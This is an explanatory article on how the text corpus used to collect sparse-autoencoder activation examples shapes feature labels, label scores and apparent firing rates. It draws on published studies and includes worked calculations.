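# Choosing the text used to collect activation examples for sparse-autoencoder features

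## What are feature activation examples, and how does a corpus produce them?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of simpler parts, called features. Training does not label these features. To find out what a feature represents, researchers run a large body of text through the language model, note where the feature is active, and read those passages. An activation example is one of these passages, shown with the feature's activation value at each token.

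The passages come from a body of text called the display corpus, which may contain web pages, program code, or chat transcripts, in one or more languages. The choice of corpus affects which passages turn up, and therefore which concept a reader associates with the feature. It also affects how often the feature appears to be active.

The display corpus can differ from the training corpus, the text the SAE was trained on. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained their SAEs on the Pile, a large public text collection, but drew their examples from OpenWebText.

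### From tokens to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation vector, a list of numbers that later layers build on. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains that one position in the vector may respond to many unrelated concepts, possibly because the model represents more concepts than the vector has positions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) spreads the same information over a much longer list in which most entries are zero.

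It does so in two steps. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for a set of SAEs on Google's Gemma 3 models, write the encoder and the decoder as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector of $n$ numbers, and $f(x)$ is the longer list of $M$ numbers, where $M$ is far larger than $n$. Entry $i$ of $f(x)$ is the activation value of feature $i$. The function $\sigma$ removes weak responses. ReLU, a common choice, sets negative values to zero, while the JumpReLU used in Gemma Scope 2 sets values below a threshold to zero, with a separate threshold learned for each feature. Column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of feature $i$, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation value.

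Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping most features off. In its basic form the loss that McDougall and colleagues describe is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

where the second term counts the active features and $\lambda$ sets how much each one costs. The average of that count over many tokens is the SAE's L0. It is small next to the size of the dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and in all three the average token had fewer than 300 features active.

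Suppose an activation vector has two numbers and the autoencoder has three features. Let $x = (2, 1)$, let the encoder rows be $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, and let every encoder bias be $-0.5$. Before ReLU, the three values are 1.5, 0.5 and −1.5. ReLU sets the last to zero, so $f(x) = (1.5, 0.5, 0)$ and two features are active. If the first two decoder directions are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and the decoder bias is $(0.4, 0.4)$, then $\hat{x} = (1.9, 0.9)$, which is close to $x$ but not equal to it. At this token, an activation example would show 1.5 for the first feature and no activation for the third.

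Once training ends, the weights are fixed, so a feature's value at a token depends only on $x$, which depends on the token and the earlier tokens the model read with it. The display corpus supplies the vectors $x$ that people can examine, but it doesn't change how feature values are computed from them.

### The collection procedure

To collect activation examples, a researcher samples documents and cuts them into context windows, each a stretch of text that the model reads in one go. Text that came before a window in the original document doesn't affect the activations inside it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) used 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public pretraining dataset, in windows of 256 tokens. Cunningham and colleagues took one 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText.

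The researcher then runs each window through the language model up to the layer of interest and passes every activation vector through the SAE's encoder. Nearly all the resulting values are zero, so only the nonzero ones and their positions need to be stored. Delphi, the open-source library that grew out of the work of Paulo and colleagues, saves the nonzero activations, their positions and the tokens. In *Automated Interpretability*, its developers recommend using at least 10 million tokens. The library also has an option to drop the special token at the start of each window.

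The researcher picks examples for each feature from this store. The simplest rule keeps the *k* passages with the highest activation. Cunningham and colleagues kept 20, and skipped any feature for which fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments showed any variation in activation. The other rule samples passages across the whole range from weak to strong activation, which tends to give broader labels. Templeton and colleagues collected both the strongest passages and random ones from "activation buckets" spaced evenly between zero and the maximum.

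Dozens of 256-token windows are too much to read, so most pipelines show the reader only a shorter stretch around an active token, called the display window. Paulo and colleagues used 32 tokens, and one of the labelling methods on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, uses 24 tokens around the strongest activation. Shortening the display window doesn't change the activation values, because the model has already processed the full context window, but it can hide what caused them. If a feature responds to something 100 tokens back, the reader will see a high value without its cause. Paulo and colleagues expected their pipeline to describe such long-range features poorly.

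The last step is to write a label, a short description of what the passages have in common. A person can do this, but it is impractical for SAEs with millions of features, so a second language model usually writes the labels. Paulo and colleagues gave 40 passages per feature to Llama 3.1 70B, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed underneath, at an estimated cost of $200 per million features. In this set-up, the labelling model works only from the annotated passages and has no access to the SAE's weights.

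Readers mostly see activation examples on a feature dashboard. *SAE Features*, Neuronpedia's guide to its dashboards, says they include summary statistics, the top activations, any automatic labels with their scores, and a box for testing the feature on new text. One dashboard, for a feature in the small model GPT-2, carries labels from two different models, "words related to dashboards" and "references to dashboard technology and features". The same page names its display corpus, 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each from OpenWebText. Readers can easily miss this detail, but anyone who generates dashboards with *SAEDashboard*, the software behind such pages, sets the corpus by entering a dataset path and a number of prompts.

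Published set-ups differ in nearly every one of these choices:

| Set-up | Display corpus | Context window | Total tokens | Display window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | OpenWebText | 64 tokens | 3.2 million | the whole fragment |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 dashboard | OpenWebText | 128 tokens | 3.1 million | varies with the labelling method |
| Paulo and colleagues | RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | 10 million | 32 tokens |
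| McDougall and colleagues | text like Gemma 3's pretraining data | 1,024 tokens | 51 million | none (firing rates only) |

### Top examples and firing rate, defined

It helps to write the corpus into the definitions. Let $D$ be a display corpus already cut into context windows, and let $a_i(t)$ be the activation value of feature $i$ at token position $t$. Then

$$T_k(i, D) = \text{the } k \text{ passages in } D \text{ with the highest peak value of } a_i$$

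$$p_i(D) = \frac{\text{number of positions } t \text{ in } D \text{ with } a_i(t) > 0}{\text{number of positions in } D}$$

A feature's top examples and its firing rate, which many dashboards list as density, depend on both the feature and the corpus. Replacing the corpus $D$ can change either result, even though feature $i$'s encoder row, direction and threshold stay the same.

Examples sampled across the activation range still depend on the corpus. Evenly spaced buckets need a maximum, which in practice is the highest activation observed in some corpus. A passage that falls in the top bucket for one corpus may fall in a middle bucket for another.

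A firing rate is therefore incomplete unless the corpus is named with it. One dashboard on Neuronpedia gives a density of 0.006 percent and lists 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens from SlimPajama, another public dataset. If the density refers to those prompts, that is roughly 190 active tokens out of 3.1 million. McDougall and colleagues computed their firing rates over 50,000 sequences and excluded special tokens, so their denominator differs both in size and in which tokens it counts.

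### A worked example: closing brackets

Suppose a feature responds to closing brackets, more strongly in program code than in prose. The numbers that follow are made up, but Cunningham and colleagues found a similar feature in the last layer of a small model. It is active on text inside parentheses and raises the probability of a closing parenthesis.

If we run this feature over 1,000 tokens of news and 1,000 tokens of code, it is active on 6 of the news tokens, a firing rate of 0.6 percent, and 80 of the code tokens, a rate of 8 percent. The top three examples from each corpus are below, with the activation value measured at the final bracket.

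| Rank | News passage | Activation | Code passage | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the World Health Organization (WHO) | 5.1 | `print(sum(map(int, row)))` | 9.3 |
| 2 | the mayor (who declined to comment) | 4.4 | `if (x[i] > y[j])` | 8.7 |
| 3 | the goalkeeper Ana Ruiz (34) | 3.8 | `items.append((k, v))` | 8.2 |

A reader who saw only the news list might label the feature "the end of a short aside or abbreviation" and consider it rare. If they saw only the code list, they might instead label it "the end of a function call or condition" and consider it common. Each label fits the examples it is based on, and a reader with only one list would have no reason to suspect that the other exists.

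Pooling the two corpora averages their firing rates in proportion to their token counts, which gives 86 active tokens in 2,000, or 4.3 percent. The top three examples all come from the code, because every code passage in the table has a higher activation than every news passage. If the researcher adds another 8,000 tokens of similar news, code makes up only a tenth of the corpus and the firing rate falls to 1.34 percent, but the top three stay the same unless the extra news contains a bracket with an activation above 8.2. One kind of text can therefore supply all the top examples even when it makes up a small share of the corpus and barely features in its description.

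### Testing a label with detection and fuzzing scores

A label written from selected passages is a guess about how the feature behaves on other passages. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) count a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples. They ask that the label also predict activation on passages that weren't used to write it, including some where the feature is inactive. In an older test, a language model uses the label to predict which tokens are active, and the predictions are then correlated with the real values. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still includes this test in its account of a typical pipeline. Paulo and colleagues introduced tests that need less compute and only yes-or-no answers.

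In detection, a scoring model gets the label and a few passages in random order, and predicts whether each passage activates the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the scoring model predicts whether the marked tokens fit the label. Paulo and colleagues scored each feature on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages, so guessing gives about 0.5. When they assigned labels to features at random, the median score was 0.51 on both tests.

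A label's fuzzing and detection scores can differ widely. Paulo and colleagues describe a Gemma 2 feature labeled as linking verbs, typically in formal or descriptive writing. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It identified the right kind of word, mostly "is", but was too vague about the sentences in which that word activates the feature.

A label can also score high without fully describing its feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, checked 50 Delphi labels by hand and rejected 19 by their own criteria for accuracy and readability. For one feature, Delphi's label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5 percent on detection, while a human label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59 percent. They suspect that the scoring model handles qualifications in labels poorly, even when the qualifications are accurate. The comparison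 between human and automatic labels covered only 27 features of a single SAE, so it is better evidence that the scores can mislead than of how much they do.

The source of the test passages matters most for the choice of corpus. Delphi divides its stored passages into one set for writing the label and another for scoring it, which guards against a label that fits only the passages the labelling model saw. However, both sets come from the same display corpus. If the invented feature above were labelled "closing brackets in program code", the label would score close to 1 on more code. But on equal numbers of news passages with and without active brackets, a scoring model that applied the label literally would answer no every time and score 0.5, the same as chance.

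## Can the same feature look like a different concept in another corpus?

The bracket feature was an invented example, but Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found the same effect in BERT, an early Google language model (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021). They studied neurons, meaning single positions in the activation vector, so their results may not hold for SAE features. Their paper is still the origin of the worry that a clear pattern in one corpus may be an accident of that corpus.

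### One neuron, four corpora

The team gathered 624,712 text samples from four corpora: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 samples from Wikipedia as a whole and 198,085 sentences from online novels. For each sample, they kept the 768-number vector from BERT's last layer at the special token that opens every input. They then ranked the samples in each corpus by the value of a chosen neuron and read the top ten.

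The top samples for neuron 221 in the same model differed across three corpora. The top Quora questions asked what particular songs meant, one by Eric Clapton and another by Tears for Fears. A reader who saw only these would call it a neuron for song titles. In the question-answering passages, the top samples opened with a date and reported an event, such as talks about a football stadium in June 2006 or an air battle in September 1940. In the top samples from novels, characters took things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

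To see how common this was, pairs of annotators read sets of ten samples and noted any pattern. They knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its samples were top-ranked or randomly chosen. Some of the top-ranked sets came from random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of the 768 numbers.

| How the ten samples were chosen | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
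|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. The illusion in the paper's title is that each list is consistent enough to support a label, but the labels differ between corpora. Each row of the table had only five to twelve sets per corpus, though the gap between 80 and 14 percent is too wide to be explained by chance. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in a direction's top ten examples is poor evidence that the model uses that direction for anything.

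### Where the patterns came from

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. One is that each corpus covers only a small part of the language. A linear classifier could predict with high accuracy which corpus a sample came from, using only the sample's vector. A neuron's top-activating samples in one corpus therefore come from a different region of the vector space than its top-activating samples in another, even when the activation values are similar.

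That explains why the patterns differ, but not why they exist. The team attributes them to the way BERT places similar sentences close together. The samples furthest along any direction are often neighbours, and neighbours tend to share a topic, even if the direction is unrelated to it. To test this, the team compared the distances among the top samples with the distances from each top sample to its nearest neighbours. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, the overlap averaged 0.026 where annotators had seen a pattern and 0.010 where they hadn't. The difference is statistically significant, but both overlaps are small, so they only modestly support the team's conclusion that the patterns arise mainly from nearness.

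The remaining cause is that the patterns found depended partly on the annotator. Some annotators found about 0.6 patterns per direction, and one found 1.6.

The team also distinguishes three ways in which a model can represent a concept:

- A **global** concept has a direction that works everywhere. If mathematics is a global concept, then moving along its direction from any starting point leads to more and more mathematical text.
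- A **dataset-level** concept has a direction that works only in the region where one corpus lies. A label for it is correct on that corpus and wrong elsewhere.
- A **local** concept is a cluster with no direction of its own. Mathematical sentences sit together, but no direction leads steadily towards them.

The team used word counts as a rough test for the first two. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Chance would produce such a trend for 1.7 percent of neuron-word pairs. The actual share was 23 to 30 percent in each corpus, but only 1.9 percent of pairs had a trend in all four. If the corpora were independent, chance would give about one pair in 13 million, so global directions do exist. But fewer than a tenth of the trends in any one corpus held in all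 of them.

### Why the highest activations depend so much on the corpus

The top-ranked samples are a tiny and unusual part of any corpus. Among the Quora questions, the 1 percent of samples furthest from all the others filled 48 percent of the top-ten places. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in the top ten for 56 different neurons. Unusual samples don't fully explain the illusion, since it persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues excluded the most distant 1 percent and then 10 percent of samples.

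A short calculation shows why a top list is less stable than an average. Suppose a corpus contains several kinds of text, and text of kind $j$ supplies $N_j$ of a feature's active tokens. The number of those tokens above a cut-off $\tau$ is, on average,

$$N_j \, P_j(a > \tau)$$

where $P_j(a > \tau)$ is the chance that an active token in that kind of text has an activation above $\tau$. For a top-20 list, $\tau$ is very high, and a modest difference in typical strength between two kinds of text becomes a very large difference in how many tokens clear it.

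Suppose a feature has 100,000 active tokens, 99,000 in web prose and 1,000 in code, and its activation values are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 in prose and 2 in code. The expected numbers of tokens above a cut-off $\tau$ are $99{,}000\,e^{-\tau}$ for prose and $1{,}000\,e^{-\tau/2}$ for code. These add up to 20 when $\tau$ is about 9.2, so code supplies about ten of the top 20 examples despite accounting for only 1 percent of the active tokens. If code's share rises to 2 percent, it supplies about 15 of the top 20, while the feature's average activation rises only from 1.01 to 1.02. If the corpus has no code, all 20 examples are prose. A researcher could make any of these changes by swapping one web collection for another with a different filter.

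### Does the problem carry over to SAE features?

The effect may be milder for SAE features. A neuron has a value for every sentence, so any corpus yields ten top samples, even if none are relevant. An SAE feature is zero on most text, so if a corpus lacks whatever the feature responds to, the list should be short or empty, and readers can see that examples are missing. SAE directions are also trained to help reconstruct activations, so they are less arbitrary than the random directions in the BERT study. Even so, one corpus may not show everything a feature responds to.

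Switching between two broad collections seems to matter little on average, since Paulo and colleagues found similar label scores with RedPajama and the Pile. The LessWrong post *Domain-specific SAEs* tried a harder test with mathematics text. It used two SAEs for Google's Gemma 2B, one trained on college mathematics textbooks and the other on whatever a general web-text SAE failed to reconstruct in those textbooks. For 100 random features from each SAE, two people wrote one label from the feature's top examples in OpenWebText and another from its top examples in mathematics text. They then scored each label for subject-specificity without knowing which SAE the feature came from. A label such as "verbs at the end of a sentence" got 0, the word "dimension" got 1, and base cases in proofs by induction got 2.

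Features from the SAE trained on the leftovers tended to score higher, and biology textbooks gave a similar result. These results show a difference between the two SAEs. A few features that the raters singled out as especially good are better evidence of the display corpus's effect. One had top mathematics passages about associativity but didn't fire on OpenWebText at all, so a reader with only web text would have had nothing to label. Another responded to expressions rewritten in factorised form and had few activations on OpenWebText. These examples are hand-picked, and the scale measures how mathematical a label is, not whether a feature's two labels agree, so the test doesn't show how often labels change between corpora.

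Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, set labels aside and tested whether a feature's values keep their meaning. They looked for features in Gemma 2 that separate questions the model can answer from questions it can't. Their starting point was 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which some passages don't contain the answer. They recorded each feature's value at the last token, kept the features that best predicted answerability, and applied those to four other datasets:

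- IDK, which has short passages and questions in the style of SQuAD.
- BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage.
- Equations, some with a variable that has no given value.
- Questions about the age of a named actor, who is either famous or invented.

On SQuAD itself, the best single features were right about 80 percent of the time. Linear probes, which are classifiers trained on the whole activation vector, reached about 90 percent. On the new datasets, the features ranged from almost random to better than the probes, according to the conference abstract of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* At the later of the two layers tested, several features did well on the equations, a few did well on IDK and the actors, and performance on BoolQ was poor. Five rewordings of the SQuAD prompt made little difference, which suggests that the kind of question mattered more than its phrasing.

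When the team searched each dataset separately, they found a feature with over 80 percent accuracy for every one. But at the earlier layer, the good features for BoolQ, the equations and the actors weren't the ones found using SQuAD. A feature that looks like "this question has an answer" on SQuAD may track something narrower, perhaps whether the passage mentions the thing in question. The problem isn't unique to SAEs, since the linear probes also varied widely and did badly on the actors. The main results use feature values from before the SAE zeroes the weak ones, but the team reached the same overall conclusion using the values a dashboard would show.

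*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tests published feature labels on 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, with the Serbian written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Karne picked features of Gemma 3 27B that fired on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, and whose Neuronpedia labels described content rather than surface form. If such a label is complete, the feature should also fire on the same sentence in Serbian. One feature labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

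| Layer | Missed in reworded English | Missed in Serbian |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 21.0% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 21.5% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 24.1% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 30.1% |

In a manual check of some of the features that missed, the labels were largely accurate for the features' own top examples but didn't indicate where they would stop applying. Karne treats the gap as an upper bound because the features were chosen for already firing in English and Russian, which favours those languages. The test also looks only at the last token of each sentence, where a related feature may have fired instead.

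In the BERT study, the labels from different corpora were unrelated to each other. Here, as in most of the SAE evidence so far, the label describes something real, but the feature covers less of it than the label implies.

### Labels from the top examples and from the whole range

If the highest activations are so sensitive to the corpus, it makes sense to sample weaker ones too. Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from only the top examples with labels written from a sample that included weaker ones. They used more than 500 features and drew equal numbers of test passages from each tenth of the activation range. Labels written from top examples scored lower on average in both detection and fuzzing. These labels were better at rejecting passages where the feature was inactive, but they missed more of the passages where it was weakly active, which a test using only the strongest passages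 would not have shown.

Two of their features show that the better rule depends on the feature:

| Feature | Examples used | Label, in short | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Buffer" | top | something that separates, shields or protects | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| "Buffer" | whole range | buffers, zones and cushions, and also "buff" and "Buffy" | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| "Leftover food" | top | food and eating, often with leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
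| "Leftover food" | whole range | words near prepositions and articles that signal possession or quantity | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The strongest passages for the "buffer" feature all concerned one idea, and only the weaker ones showed that film-buff and vampire-slayer vocabulary also activated it. For the "leftover food" feature, however, the weaker passages made the label worse. They were so varied that the labelling model missed the theme and described grammar instead, producing a label that was barely better than guessing.

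Whole-range sampling reduces the influence of a few extreme passages, but it can't add text that the corpus lacks. If the display corpus contained no television writing, "Buffy" would be missing from both samples. Whole-range sampling can also miss text that is in the corpus but rare. In the calculation above, a random sample of 20 active tokens would include a code token only about one time in five, whereas the top 20 would include ten.

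### Several meanings, a narrow corpus, or noise?

There are three possible reasons why a feature might get different labels in two corpora. The feature may respond to several unrelated things, or to one broad thing of which each corpus shows only a part, as with the closing brackets. Or the reader of the examples may have found a pattern unrelated to why the feature fired. Testing the feature on new passages can show which explanation is right.

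Noise is the easiest explanation to rule out, because a label for an imagined pattern shouldn't predict the feature's activations on new text. This can be tested by scoring each label on passages from its own corpus that weren't used to write it. Paulo and colleagues ran their pipeline on an SAE with random weights. The labelling model still produced labels, but their median scores were 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely better than guessing. The annotators in the BERT study saw patterns for 82 percent of random directions, but had no held-out test of those patterns.

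Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, ran a similar check on neurons in GPT-2 XL. Their method writes five labels per neuron and measures how well each one separates activating text from other text, where 0.5 is chance. The best of the five averaged 0.85, while the average over all five was 0.54. When the team wrote labels from shuffled, unrelated sentences, the best of five still averaged 0.68. Picking the best of five raises the score even for meaningless labels, so anyone who tries several labels and keeps the best one needs a random baseline that gets the same number of tries.

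A label may score well without reflecting anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with randomised weights. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the labels scored about as well as those for the properly trained models. The features of the randomised models tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens. A label can predict those patterns, but they come from the text rather than from anything the model learned.

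Once both labels hold up on their own corpora, the next step is to test whether the feature has several meanings or one broad meaning, using passages that fit a broad description but resemble neither list. A feature for closing brackets in general should also activate on those in legal citations and chemical formulas, while a feature with two separate meanings, function calls and short asides, should not. For the "buffer" feature, one can test "buffet" and "buffalo". Both should activate it if it responds to the letters "buff", provided the model splits the words into similar tokens, but neither should if it combines a few unrelated concepts. If the corpus has no suitable passages, a language model can write some.

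Clustering helps to find candidate meanings. Kopf and colleagues take 1,000 passages from the top 1 percent of a neuron's or feature's activations, group them into five clusters by similarity and label each cluster. A GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier work had marked as possibly having a single meaning received labels about quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles. Because the number of clusters is fixed, even a feature with one meaning gets five labels, and the method relies on the similarity of those labels to show that they describe the same thing. Clusters alone can't distinguish a feature with several meanings from a feature with one broad meaning, because a general bracket feature would also split neatly into code and prose.

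Another check is whether a feature's label also fits text that activates the feature weakly. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to rate, from 0 to 3, how well a label fitted the text at many activation levels. If the label fits strongly activating passages but fits weaker ones much worse, the feature has either a second meaning or a broader one than the label describes. Rating each corpus separately would show whether the fit drops sharply at the same activation level in both.

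A label broad enough to cover every list may fit many other features equally well. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) calls this collision, the reverse of one feature having many meanings. For example, "closing brackets" isn't a useful label if it would describe thirty features in the same SAE.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that sorts such failures across a whole SAE, using labels from three labelling models and scores from three tests. A person assigns a small set of features to categories, and a classifier trained on those choices categorises the rest. "Noisy activation" means that the examples share no coherent pattern. "Missed context" means that they share a topic, domain or tone that the labels left out, and "missed syntax" means the same for a surface pattern, such as a common piece of a word. The narrower "buffer"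 label may belong under "missed syntax". Disagreement between labelling models is a useful sign that something is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are right, because models that read examples from a single corpus can all miss the same thing. For example, three labelling models given neuron 221's Quora questions would probably all have answered "song titles".

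## Why does a feature look dead or dense in one corpus and not in another?

Changing the corpus can also change how often a feature fires, and sometimes leaves it with no activation examples. Researchers call a feature dead if it never fires, and dense if it fires on a large share of tokens, commonly more than one in ten. The same feature can therefore be dead or dense in one corpus and not in another.

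### Firing rates on a mixed corpus

Most display corpora combine several sources, and, as with the bracket feature, each source counts towards the overall firing rate in proportion to its tokens. If source $D_j$ supplies a share $w_j$ of the tokens in corpus $D$, then

$$p_i(D) = \sum_j w_j \, p_i(D_j)$$

Suppose a feature fires on one in 1,000 tokens in scientific papers and never fires elsewhere. In a web crawl where one in 10,000 tokens comes from papers, it fires on one token in 10 million. In a corpus where a tenth of the tokens come from papers, it fires on one token in 10,000, a thousand times as often.

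The same sum applies to dense features. Suppose another feature fires on 40 percent of Korean tokens and 0.1 percent of all others. In a corpus that is 2 percent Korean, its firing rate is 0.9 percent, too low to call it dense. The rate passes the 10 percent mark once about a quarter of the corpus is Korean.

### The chance of seeing no activation

If a feature fires at rate $p$, each token has a chance of $1 - p$ of leaving it inactive. For $N$ independent tokens, the chance that the feature never fires is

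$$(1 - p)^N \approx e^{-Np}$$

where the approximation holds for small $p$. The product $Np$ is the expected number of firings. With $p$ at 3 in 10 million and $N$ at 10 million, we expect three firings, and the chance of none is $e^{-3}$, or about 5 percent. The scientific-paper feature has an expected count of one in 10 million tokens of the web crawl, so it has a 37 percent chance of looking dead there. In the corpus with more papers, the expected count is 1,000 and the chance of none is practically zero.

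The formula also gives an approximate upper limit on the rate of a feature that hasn't fired. If a feature hasn't fired in $N$ tokens, its rate is probably below $3/N$, because a feature with a higher rate would have had at least a 95 percent chance of firing. A feature that hasn't fired in 10 million tokens could therefore still have a rate of up to about 3 in 10 million.

Among many rare features, some will be silent by chance. If 10,000 features each fire on an average of 3 in 10 million tokens, about 500 of them will be silent on any one sample of 10 million tokens. On a fresh sample from the same corpus, only about 25 of those 500 would be silent again. A feature whose subject is missing from the corpus would be silent both times, so a second sample helps to separate chance from missing text. Adding more text helps only if the feature can fire on it. On a mixed corpus, the expected number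 of firings, $Np$, is the sum over all sources, and another 10 million tokens of news add nothing to that sum if the feature never fires on news.

### Activations come in bursts

The formula assumes that firings are independent, but in real text they cluster. A feature for volcanoes might fire thirty times in an article about Etna and not once in the next thousand articles. If firings come in bursts of $b$ tokens, the expected number of bursts is $Np/b$, and the chance of seeing none becomes

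$$e^{-Np/b}$$

If the feature fires in bursts of ten, the three firings expected in the earlier example amount to only 0.3 expected bursts, and the chance of seeing no activation rises from 5 percent to about 74 percent. The highest firing rate compatible with 10 million tokens and no activation rises tenfold, to about 3 in a million.

Two studies support the idea of bursts, although neither gives a typical length for every feature. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) found that SAE features persist over longer stretches of text in deeper layers. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) measured how strongly the activation vector still points in a feature's direction some tokens after the feature has fired. This signal faded more slowly in ordinary documents than in text spliced from sentences of different documents. The evidence for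 bursts is indirect, because the study measured the signal along the feature's direction and not the firing itself. The speed of fading also varied widely between features, which suggests that a single correction for a whole SAE would be too strong for some features and too weak for others.

For a feature tied to a topic, the number of separate documents may matter more than the number of tokens. Ten million tokens make about 39,000 windows of 256 tokens. If a topic appears in one in 20,000 windows, there is about a 14 percent chance that the sample contains no window on that topic, however often the feature fires within such windows.

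### The same SAE on RedPajama and the Pile

Paulo and colleagues counted inactive features for Gemma 2 9B on samples of 10 million tokens. Most of their counts are averages over the model's layers for SAEs with about 131,000 features.

| SAE width | Display corpus | Context window | Never fired | Fired rarely or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131k features | RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | 15% | 30% |
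| 131k features | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 tokens | 5% | not given |
| 131k features | the Pile | 256 tokens | 1% | 15% |
| 16k features | RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | not given | about 10% |

The last column covers features that never fired or fired at most about 200 times in 10 million tokens, which is a maximum rate of about 2 in 100,000.

The cleanest comparison is between RedPajama-v2 and the Pile at 256 tokens, because only the text differs. The share of silent features fell from 15 percent on RedPajama-v2 to 1 percent on the Pile, a difference of about 18,000 features in each layer's SAE. Chance alone would leave about the same number silent in two samples of the same size. Paulo and colleagues describe the Pile as a closer match to the SAE's training corpus. They used RedPajama-v2 to train their own SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, so it isn't a poor corpus in general. The two collections differ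 in many ways, so the counts don't show which part of the Pile activated the missing features.

On RedPajama-v2, lengthening the window from 256 tokens to 1,024, the length used in training, cut the share of silent features from 15 percent to 5 percent. The source of the text stayed the same, but the model could use more preceding text, which changes the activation vectors. If the total stayed at 10 million tokens, there were also only a quarter as many windows. Fewer windows usually mean fewer separate documents, which should have left more features silent, but the benefit of longer context evidently outweighed that.

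Comparing the two SAE widths is harder. About 10 percent of the smaller SAE's features fired fewer than 200 times on RedPajama-v2, against 30 percent for the larger one. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE learned more features specific to its training data. But a larger SAE would have more rare features even without any such specialisation. Every active feature on every token adds to some feature's count, so the firing rates of all the features must add up to L0:

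$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i(D) = L_0(D)$$

The average firing rate across features is L0, the average number of features active per token, divided by the number of features, $M$. If L0 is 50, the average feature fires about 3,800 times in 10 million tokens in an SAE with 131,072 features, and about 30,500 times in one with 16,384. A cut-off of 200 firings is about a twentieth of the larger SAE's average but less than a hundredth of the smaller one's, so more of the larger SAE's features will fall below it.

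*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) reports this shift in SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, where wider SAEs had lower firing rates with L0 fixed at 50. Running both Gemma SAEs on the Pile would help separate the two explanations. If the larger SAE has more features tied to its training data, switching from RedPajama-v2 to the Pile should reduce its share of rare features more than the smaller SAE's.

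### Dead in training or silent on display

Some features really are dead. A feature that stops firing during training contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so in a standard set-up the reconstruction error gives it no signal to change and it tends to stay off. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that up to 90 percent of features died when training included no countermeasures. Only 7 percent were dead in an SAE of 16 million features whose training started the encoder's weights as a copy of the decoder's and added a loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones miss. The paper also notes that only 12 million of the 34 million features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE were alive.

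A training failure is easiest to see when the training method changes but the text doesn't. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical text retrieval, counts a feature as dead only if it fires on neither the passages nor the search queries in the training data. In one SAE with 9,216 features, an average of 2,713 were dead by this test. Adding a similar extra loss reduced the average to 38 on the same text, so the corpus can't explain the difference.

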